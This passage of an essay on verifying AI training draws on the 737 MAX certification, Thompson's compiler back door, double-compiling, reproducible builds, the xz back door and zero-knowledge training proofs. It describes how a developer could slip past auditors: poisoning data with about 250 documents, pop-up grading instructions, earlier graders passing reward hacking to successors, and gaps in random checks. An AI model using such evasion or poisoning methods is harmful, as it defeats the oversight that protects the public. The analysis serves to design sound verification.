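The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effects. Checking every combination would be impractical, because 201 changes make 20,100 pairs, not counting combinations with unchanged parts. The team therefore wanted reviewers to start from the whole aircraft, including its crew, and to assume that a change affects everything until someone shows otherwise. In AI development, an unchanged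 data filter could become a hazard, as the sensor did, if a new research agent came to depend on it.

Many of Boeing's submissions were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them, which made the problem harder to see. The FAA and Boeing also wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

### Assessments that Boeing did not redo

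The certificate came a year after the expansion of MCAS, so there was time to reassess the system. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the expansion many times and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. This may well be true, but telling some officials about a change does not replace repeating the analysis that the approval depends on.

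The analysis also made assumptions that fit the aircraft poorly. To show that pilots could cope with a badly set stabiliser, Boeing tested a movement of 0.6 degrees, the distance the pilots' electric controls move it in 3 seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS moves the stabiliser faster and would have moved it 0.81 degrees in the same time.

The estimate of how often MCAS might fail dangerously had a different weakness. The required probability for a "hazardous" failure was no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of a failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time:

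10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The equipment therefore needed to be only a thousandth as reliable as one would infer from the headline figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that this was not standard practice for such an assessment.

MCAS grew before the certificate was issued, so a recertification trigger that applied only afterward would have missed the change. The review team recommended that the FAA build feedback into the certification process, so that a design change prompts a return to the safety assessment.

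### Dependence on the applicant

US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private individuals. In practice, large manufacturers have units of their own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers. That office covered all of Boeing's airliners.

The FAA at first delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Special Committee. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, by the House committee's count. The FAA had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it delegated approval of the other, which it had just rejected because some of the information needed correcting.

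The Special Committee regards such handovers as normal, since the FAA delegates more tasks as it gains confidence in the design and the company's staff. It rejects the term "self-certification" and points out that Congress told the FAA to delegate more in 2012 and again in 2018. But the FAA's confidence in the MAX rested largely on what Boeing had told it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some FAA staff knew about MCAS but had been told about it in fragments. The review team believed the FAA would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if it had known the full details.

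In December 2015, one of Boeing's delegated staff asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design kept the single sensor. The review team found signs of undue pressure on these employees. They also had to try to settle questions inside their own unit before taking them to the FAA. Outside auditors of AI companies also depend on the company, which chooses what to show them.

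### Pressure to avoid retraining pilots

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save its customers money. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders, including Europe's regulator, as an addition to Speed Trim. One of Boeing's delegated employees agreed to the plan.

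On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the larger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign, or whether Boeing's silence was deliberate deception or poor judgement. The committee's Republicans called the whole report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but much of this account comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

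Any inheritance rule creates a similar temptation if a fresh audit is slow or expensive. An AI developer could describe a new training method as an extension of an approved one and be technically correct, as Boeing was when it described MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim.

### Whether a new certificate would have helped

The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer MAX, and reported that each of them said no. Under a new certificate, Boeing would have had to recertify many parts that had already flown for years on earlier 737s. The committee also argued that amended certificates bring safety improvements into service sooner, because manufacturers can add the improvements to proven designs. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. These figures cover both new and derivative designs,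 so they do not show that derivatives are safer, but the decline would be hard to explain if derivative certification were generally dangerous.

A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to the Senate that the committee's conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid fitting modern crew alerts. In a letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020), Senator Maria Cantwell objected that the report fell short.

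The engineer has a point that the alerts might have reduced the pilots' confusion. But a new certificate would not have made Boeing update its safety assessment when it expanded MCAS, or enlarged the FAA's office. The amended route wasn't especially quick either, since it took five years and the FAA typically takes five to eight to issue a type certificate. The Special Committee itself wanted reviewers to look more closely at how changes interact with the rest of the aircraft and build up over time.

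### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it may not delegate certain critical findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Congress also barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX fleet.

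In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors. The FAA (2022) then set out a plan to act on the Special Committee's recommendations, including those on delegation and amended certificates.

The FAA continued to delegate certification work to Boeing after the crashes, although in 2019 it took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts. This was a production failure, unlike the earlier crashes, and the FAA capped Boeing's output. The next month, a group of experts whose review Congress had required reported that Boeing's delegated staff could still face retaliation. The FAA still renewed Boeing's delegated authority in May 2025 for three years. In September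 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

### Accepting another state's certificate

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. For a new design, a foreign regulator usually relies on most of the home regulator's findings and examines selected subjects itself. European and Canadian authorities reviewed the MAX in this way before the crashes, and both approved it. A second review adds less protection than it seems to when both regulators depend on the manufacturer for information about the design.

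After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on March 11, 2019, and Europe's regulator followed on March 12. The United States grounded it on March 13, the last country to do so, according to the House committee. *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, from AviationPros, describes the later international review as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among the world's regulators.

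The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Europe's regulator did its own review and followed in January 2021. It added conditions that let pilots silence a false stall warning and bar them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX in January 2023.

These states could withdraw their trust because the crashes were public and the aircraft were flying in their airspace. A government that had accepted a rival's certificate for an AI research process might have neither advantage, because the dangerous model could run entirely inside the rival's data centres and its developer could keep a failure secret. In that case, the government would need, as a condition of accepting the certificate, the right to see changes as they happen and to test some of the resulting models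 independently.

Such access had limits even among cooperating states. China's regulator had a place on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, but US export controls restricted some of the information the team could see about an airliner that Boeing was selling to Chinese airlines.

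## Compilers and software builds: clean source code, compromised product

Reviewers of the 737 MAX passed over a sensor because Boeing had not changed it, and software reviewers can make the same mistake with the tools that build a program. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source code and trust the compiler without checking it. But a tampered compiler can add hidden behaviour to the programs it produces, including the next compiler, even when all the source code is clean. In AI research, earlier models now help build later ones, much as a compiler helps build the next compiler.

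### Thompson's compiler

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made it famous in his Turing Award lecture. The published version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), builds up the attack in three stages.

He starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

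The second stage shows how a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. The C compiler is itself written in C, where programmers write \n for a new line. The part of the compiler's source code that handles \n does not include the number that stands for a new line. It uses \n again, which works because the previous compiler already contains the number. When Thompson wanted to add \v, for a vertical tab, he had to write its number, 11, into the source code once. After compiling that version, he could replace the 11 with \v, and every later compiler would get the number from the compiler before it, even though the 11 no longer appeared in the source code.

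In the third stage, Thompson used the same effect for an attack. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program's source code and produce a version that also accepted a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both changes back in. He could then compile this version once, install it and restore the original source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source would produce another tampered compiler, which would add the back door to the login program even when that program's source was clean.

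Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects users from untrusted code. Wheeler recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Compilers have also been attacked outside the laboratory. In 2009, researchers found Win32.Induc, a virus that infected Delphi compilers, which then infected every program they compiled.

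### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's compiler reproduces its tampering when it recompiles its own source code, so it would pass the obvious test of checking whether the same executable comes out. Wheeler developed a better test, which uses a second, unrelated compiler, from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998.

Suppose an inspector wants to check compiler A, whose developers say that they produced it with an earlier compiler, P. The inspector has the source code of both, s_A and s_P, and a trusted compiler T from another supplier. Writing c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source code s, the inspector compiles twice:

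stage 1 = c(s_P, T)

stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1)

The inspector then compares stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

T and the compiler that produced P will translate the same source code into different machine instructions, so stage 1 will look nothing like P and may run much more slowly. But stage 1 and P come from the same source code, which determines how they translate other programs. If both are sound, they must turn s_A into identical files. If A contains a back door that is absent from the source code, stage 2 will lack it and differ from A.

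Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source code. The most important assumption is that T does not contain the same hidden tampering, though it may have other faults that don't affect this calculation. T must also interpret the language of s_P in the same way, and the compiler that s_P describes must be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

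These conditions favour the inspector, because an attacker would have to tamper with A and T in matching ways, usually without knowing which compiler the inspector will choose as T. The inspector could even write a simple compiler and keep it secret.

Wheeler tried the method on two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly and passed the simple test of recompiling themselves. Double-compiling exposed the corrupted one, and the differing lines showed that it checked for a login program.

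Honest compilers took more work to test. A small C compiler called tcc failed to match at first, partly because it stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without setting the last two. Wheeler also tested GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. Attempts to reproduce the copy of GCC in the Fedora operating system had failed because Fedora had not fully recorded how it built that copy, so Wheeler built a new one. The files still differed, and after a long search he found that GCC's build process reused an old component that its documentation said it rebuilt. The files matched once he corrected this.

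A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it. A match also covers only the version tested. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, where an attacker puts malicious code into version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. If the developers compile version 3 with the tampered version 2, the tampering survives, and an inspector who checks only the source of versions 1 and 3 finds nothing wrong. The safest defence is to repeat the test on every version before using it as a compiler.

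### Rebuilding Debian

Most people install software as executables and never see the source code. A reproducible build lets them check whether the executable matches the source. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. If several independent parties rebuild a program and get the published file, an attacker cannot have altered that file by compromising only the publisher's build machine.

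Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, is one of the largest projects to attempt this. By May 2026, independent rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in its next release, forky, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. The rebuilders use a file in which Debian recorded the tools and versions used to build each package. A separate stress test by Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, deliberately varies the build conditions and reproduces 95.4%.

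The remaining packages are not necessarily suspicious. Levsen lists timestamps and the names of folders on the build machine as common causes of a mismatch. But tampering would be harder to notice in a package that never matches. In May, Debian began blocking new packages that others cannot reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, as Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026). In a follow-up message, Gevers said the team would allow exceptions.

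Debian has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade, and other software is far behind. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that Python's main package collection has no defined way to make them. This matters for AI because Python is the default language for AI work, according to Dietrich and White (2026) in *No Snake Oil*. They studied 12,180 popular Python releases and found that two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Using software that disregards harmless differences, they could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source code were equivalent to the published versions.

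Software also becomes harder to reproduce over time. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical, so about 78% of the versions could still be reproduced. Most failures came from missing components. An AI developer that deletes old models or training data would likewise prevent anyone from repeating its work.

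Reproducible builds do not stop Thompson's attack. If everyone rebuilds a program with the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered result. An inspector needs double-compiling, or some other check on the compiler, to rule this out. Levsen also notes that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly.

### The xz back door

An attacker can also exploit differences between the source code people review and the package a project releases. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used throughout Linux systems, and found a back door. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one part of it was in the release archives, the packaged source code from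 which Debian and others build their copies, but not in the public repository, where developers normally read and discuss changes. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files.

The archives carried a valid signature. Larhzu (2024), the project's original maintainer, confirmed that a second maintainer using the name Jia Tan had created and signed both compromised releases. According to TechTarget, Jia Tan had compromised the project over two years. The signature identified who had made the archives but could not verify that they matched the repository.

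Rebuilding would not have exposed the back door either, because anyone who started from the same archive would have reproduced it. Finding it required comparing the archive with the repository, which can be laborious. Reproducible Builds describes a test of this comparison on 2,984 Python packages. Version labels were enough to find the matching repository code for 85% of them. For the rest, reviewers would have had to search more than 10.3 million recorded changes, but a new tool that matches files by their content cut this to under 65,000.

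### The earlier model as part of the toolchain

A toolchain is the set of programs that turn source code into a finished product. In AI development, the training recipe corresponds to the source code and the finished weights to the executable. The toolchain includes the training software and any earlier model that writes code, generates data or grades answers for its successor. A process certificate that covers only the visible code does not cover that earlier model.

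Suppose a recipe contains the instruction "score each answer with model 7". An inspector can read this line and confirm that the developer followed it, but the scores depend on model 7's weights. Similarly, the source code of Thompson's compiler uses \v without defining its value, which comes from an earlier version of the compiler.

Of the three kinds of contribution, code is the easiest to review, because an inspector can read what the model wrote. But if a copy of the same model reviews the code, both copies may miss the same things. Generated data is also readable, but there is far more of it, and experimenters have found that models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. The xz attacker relied on reviewers paying less attention to test data than to code.

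An inspector can learn even less from grades, because each one is just a number. Suppose model 7 grades a million answers, all the grades are used in training, and 1,000 of them unfairly favour a certain kind of answer. An inspector who rechecks 500 grades at random has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing none of the unfair ones. An inspector who does see one may take it for a reasonable difference of opinion.

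Thompson had to plan his attack, and Wheeler considers it extremely unlikely that a compiler would acquire such a mechanism by accident. But a model can pass a flaw to its successors without anyone planning it. If it tends to accept software that passes tests by taking shortcuts, it may give high grades to a successor that takes shortcuts, and that successor may grade the next generation the same way. A government would therefore have reason to examine the earlier model even if it trusted the developer's intentions.

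Even if only certified models may contribute to a successor, someone has to examine the first model in the line by other means. Later generations also need checking because of pop-up attacks. If inspectors audited the recipe only at generations 5 and 10, a developer could add a harmful grading instruction at generation 7 and remove it at generation 8. The recipe at generation 10 would look clean, but the models might still have the tendency that the instruction produced.

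A modest first step, modeled on Debian's records, would be to extend the provenance rule for training data to code and grades, and to record each model's instructions and settings as well as its version. Cannon notes that a record of the tools is useful even when nobody can reproduce the file exactly, because it shows who used a tool that later proves to be compromised. With such records, inspectors who found a fault in model 7 could identify every successor it had helped to build.

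### Double-compiling a model

The two stages that Wheeler's dissertation describes for compilers translate fairly directly to AI. Suppose a developer used model P to help build model A. An inspector would first train a substitute for P, following P's recipe but using an independent model T wherever the developer had used P's predecessor. The inspector would then follow A's recipe, using the substitute in place of P, and compare the result with A.

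This would require complete recipes, all the original data that people supplied, and enough computing power for two more training runs. T would have to write code, generate data and grade answers at the required level, and be free of influence from the developer's models, including through their output in its training data. A rival state might supply T and keep it secret, as Wheeler suggests for compilers, but the developer would then have to let the rival's model work with its recipe. Wheeler's "trusted build agents", organisations that run the test for others and publish only fingerprints of the files, might make this more acceptable.

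The larger obstacle is the comparison. The substitute for P would not work exactly as P does, because T would have written different practice problems and given different grades, so A's successor recipe would run on different data. One changed example alters the slope ∇L in one training step, and every later step then starts from different weights. Even with identical data, two runs normally diverge unless the developer fixes the random starting weights, the order of the data and the order in which the processors add numbers. Fixing these can slow training.

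Two models can also behave identically but have different weights. A layer in a neural network consists of many units that do similar calculations, and reordering the units along with their connections does not change the results. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000!, or about 4 × 10^2567, possible orders, so two independently trained models would not match bit for bit even if both were sound. Wheeler could trace each mismatch between compilers to a cause, such as the two stray bytes in tcc, but a mismatch between models would be normal and would not be evidence of tampering.

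The inspector would need a looser definition of "equal". Wheeler faced a similar problem when he considered applying his method to computer chips. Real chips have small defects, so chips that work equally well would fail a strict comparison. He suggested measuring them in enough ways to conclude that they were probably equal. For models, the natural measurement is behaviour on a large set of tasks.

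But comparing behaviour would lose the main advantage of double-compiling, which is that nobody has to guess what triggers the misbehaviour. The corrupted Lisp compiler in Wheeler's test handled an ordinary program correctly but misbehaved on particular inputs, such as a login program and the compiler's own clean source code. Comparing whole files exposed the corruption without testing those inputs. An inspector comparing how two models behave would see a difference only if a test task happened to trigger it.

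Agreement between the models would also be weaker evidence. In an experiment that Wheeler discusses, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Wheeler argues that this matters little for his method, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same elaborate tampering by accident. But two language models trained on much of the same internet text could easily share an ordinary fault, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and comparing them would not reveal it.

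A statistical version could still be useful. An inspector could train ten small models with the same recipe, five using the developer's grader and five using an independent one. If only the five trained with the developer's grader take forbidden shortcuts, that grader is the likely cause. There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten, so if the grader made no difference, the chance that the five models taking shortcuts would be these five is 1/252, or about 0.4%. However, the inspector would have to know which trait to look for, and a fault in a large model might not appear in small ones.

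### No specification for a trained model

Even with a perfect comparison, compilers would differ from training because a programming language has rules that define what each instruction must do. If a C program prints the sum of 2 and 2, every sound compiler must turn it into an executable that prints 4. Wheeler can therefore define an executable as corresponding to its source code if it always behaves as the source code specifies, and any other behaviour is an error, whether or not someone intended it.

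A training recipe specifies a calculation, but not how the resulting model should behave in situations that the data and graders do not settle. Suppose model A refuses a user's request and the inspector's version of A carries it out. Both models may be correct results of their training runs, and the recipe does not specify which response is right. To call one of them faulty, the inspector would need a separate standard for behaviour and have to test the models against it.

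This also limits what an inspector could learn by reproducing a training run exactly. If the developer made training deterministic and the inspector repeated the run with the original data and grades, an exact match would rule out a secret dataset or a later change to the weights. With a compiler, the inspector could then read the source code to find out what the executable does. A training recipe and its data can also be read, but nobody can yet work out from them which of several possible tendencies the training will produce.

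## Proving that a training run followed a declared recipe

Repeating a training run exactly would take an inspector as much computing power as the original, and the developer would have to hand over its data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both problems. It is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe how a developer could use such proofs to show that it pretrained a large model by its declared recipe. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. So far the system is a design, supported by measurements of a few of its parts.

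### Snapshots, transcripts and secure chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they hold in memory. Developers would also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that every saved copy came from a declared run. They could use the transcripts to enforce limits on computing power, types of data or the share of reinforcement learning. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for the largest runs.

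A transcript is useful only if the developer cannot fake it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. A dishonest developer could choose the starting weights and the order of the data so that a harmless dataset appeared to lead to a model trained on something else. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the random seed, the number that determines both, from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one character of the data changes both the starting weights and the order, so the developer cannot work backwards from a finished model.

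They also found that a model briefly memorizes its most recent training data, which lowers its loss on that data at the next saved checkpoint. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, they used this effect to detect checkpoints spliced in from another run and data that the developer had declared but skipped. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training run.

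Secretly added data are harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. The verifier has to retrain suspicious segments and compare the results, and a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data and weights. It does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training, so nobody can fingerprint them in advance.

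In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) instead use a security chip found in most servers to sign a record linking a model's weights to its code and data. Their proof of concept works only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and does not detect poisoned data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to hardware solutions because a handful of companies make the chips, and a state may not trust a rival's supplier. They expect that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach data centres.

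### Zero-knowledge proofs and Merkle trees

A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who suspects that they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anyone who can see the colours always knows whether the friend swapped them, while someone bluffing guesses right half the time. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red. Proofs about computer programs are much more elaborate, but they too rely on random questions that a cheat would probably get wrong.

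The developer also needs a way to commit to a large dataset in advance without publishing it. One way is a Merkle tree. The developer takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, called the root. For a billion documents this takes 30 rounds, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Changing any document changes the root. To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the document and 30 other fingerprints, from which anyone can recalculate the root. The developer can also do this check inside a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has such a document without revealing it.

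### The protocol

Before training, the developer publishes a commitment

C = H( H(S) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀) )

where S is a specification of one training step, D is the dataset, W₀ is the initial weights, H is a fingerprint, R is a Merkle root, and ‖ means that the items are joined together. The specification lists every operation in the model, the precision of the numbers, the method of updating the weights and the seed for shuffling the data. The auditor sees only its fingerprint, although other public information would give away the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

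At this stage the commitment is only a declaration of intent. In the next stage, the genesis proof, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them from the initial weights, then proves that the examples belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. The auditor picks the examples after the developer has published the commitment, so the developer cannot tailor an answer to them in advance.

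During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six arrays of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and links the roots in a chain so that it can't alter earlier ones later. The auditor has already chosen a secret seed that determines which steps to check, but reveals it only once the chain is frozen, because a developer that knew which steps would be checked could cheat on the others.

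To answer a challenge, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the resulting numbers into a public checking program. The program confirms that the numbers match the published roots and recalculates a random sample of them. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves that a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The auditor can verify the proof on a laptop in milliseconds.

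Most of the savings come from doing the heavy calculation outside the proof and checking only a sample of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They estimate the costs of their own protocol for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Proving a full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, while checking a single operation would take about 20 seconds and cost $12. A mix of 10,610 challenges, mostly small ones, would cost about $326,000 on a $100 million training run. These figures depend on an assumed proving speed that the researchers have not yet measured.

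The developer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum amount of computing power, a ban on reinforcement learning, or a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. For computing power, the proof for step t includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

where f(t) is the computation in that step. The proof fails if the total exceeds the limit. This would be useful for the EU AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations to identify models with systemic risk but relies on developers to report their own totals.

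All of these records come from the developer, which could publish a consistent account of an imaginary run while its chips trained something else. To get independent evidence, the auditor installs network taps, devices that fingerprint the traffic on the cables between machines, and challenges include a check that the sampled numbers appear in that traffic. The taps would also reveal extra training steps, because these would cause more exchanges between machines than the developer had declared. They cannot detect traffic between chips inside the same machine. A cheaper version uses network cards with signed software, but then the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

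### What random checks can miss

If a fraction f of the entries in an array are wrong and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every error is (1 − f)^k. With 1% of the entries wrong and 4,605 checks, the chance is 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰.

This figure applies to one array in a step that the auditor has already chosen to check. The auditor also has to choose a step where something went wrong, and samples only a small share of the run. The chance of finding a problem therefore depends heavily on how widespread it is:

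| What the auditor samples | What is wrong | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,605 entries of one array | 1% of the entries | almost certain |
| 1,000 of 100,000 training steps | 1,000 steps | 99.996% |
| 1,000 of 100,000 training steps | 1 step | 1% |
| 10,000 of a billion documents | 250 documents | 0.25% |

Sampling works well against a developer that wants to hide a much larger run. If the developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half of the steps will contain undeclared data, and seven checks will have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. If it trains on ten times as much as it declared, about nine in ten steps will contain undeclared data, and two checks will have about the same chance.

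In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that adding about 250 documents to the training data could alter a model's behaviour. If the developer adds 250 documents after committing to the dataset and spreads them over 250 steps, a sample of 1,000 steps has about a 92% chance of including at least one of those steps. If all the documents are in one step, the chance is only 1%.

But if the 250 documents are already in the committed dataset, training on them is part of the declared recipe, and every proof about the training steps will pass. The auditor would have to find the documents by inspecting the data. That would mean sampling about 12 million of the billion documents for a 95% chance of drawing even one, and then recognising it as harmful. Running a classifier over the whole dataset would remove the sampling problem, but if the classifier is public, a developer could test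 its documents beforehand and keep only those it doesn't flag.

An isolated error is also weak evidence of cheating. Chips occasionally corrupt numbers without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They leave open how an auditor could distinguish these faults from changes a developer disguised as faults.

### Making training repeatable

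The checking program compares numbers bit by bit, so the developer must be able to repeat a step exactly, including the order of additions. The order matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for running language models, avoids the problem by replacing the usual arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers. The developer must then use the whole-number version in practice, or the proof will be about a different calculation from the one they ran.

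Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the usual arithmetic but force the chips to add in a fixed order. They measured the slowdown on one machine with eight chips, training a model with 7 billion weights. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 word fragments, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. They add 0.5–1.5% for calculating fingerprints, which gives an estimated total slowdown of 2–10%.

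That is a long extrapolation, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. The overhead also rose with sequence length, so training on longer sequences would probably exceed the range. The measurements also don't cover tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share a single calculation. Existing ways of making tensor parallelism repeatable reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss.

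An auditor could instead tolerate small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) have verifiers repeat random parts of a fine-tuning run on other chips and reject the run if the gradients differ by more than they do in honest runs. None of the attacks tested in the paper succeeded, and the method added 14.3% to the computation. But the verifiers need the training data and intermediate weights, and the scheme relies on financial deposits to discourage cheating, which would do little to deter a government.

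In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a quick fingerprint of the weights after every update and replay a random sample of the updates. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and their method made training at most 19% longer for the largest model size. To keep the overhead low, they run part of the system in a disguised program on the developer's own machines and assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research results, one of their intended uses, but a state would have far more reason and more resources to break the program.

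Rounding also rules out a faster check of the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, an auditor can choose a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong C will almost certainly fail this check if the arithmetic is exact, but rounding can make the two sides differ even when C is correct, so the protocol has to sample individual entries instead.

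Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that efficient checks are possible when both sides round their numbers. Their method rejects, with high probability, any answer further than a chosen distance from the exact one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a shortcut of this kind for training could cut the computation needed for the most demanding part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100. But a check that tolerates rounding would also tolerate deliberate changes of the same size, and nobody knows how much a developer could achieve with many such changes.

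### Gaps in the design

The protocol covers only dense pretraining, in which the model uses all its weights for every word fragment. This excludes mixtures of experts, which send each fragment to a few of many subnetworks. Some of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are built this way. The protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, which is a more serious omission for a process certificate because that is the stage where graders reward behaviour and reward hacking arises.

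Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension to reinforcement learning. The developer would commit to the rule for grading the model's attempts and to the random seeds used to generate them, so that a checker could reproduce the attempts. If the grader is a trained model, the developer would also need to make a commitment covering the grader's training. They suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can grade.

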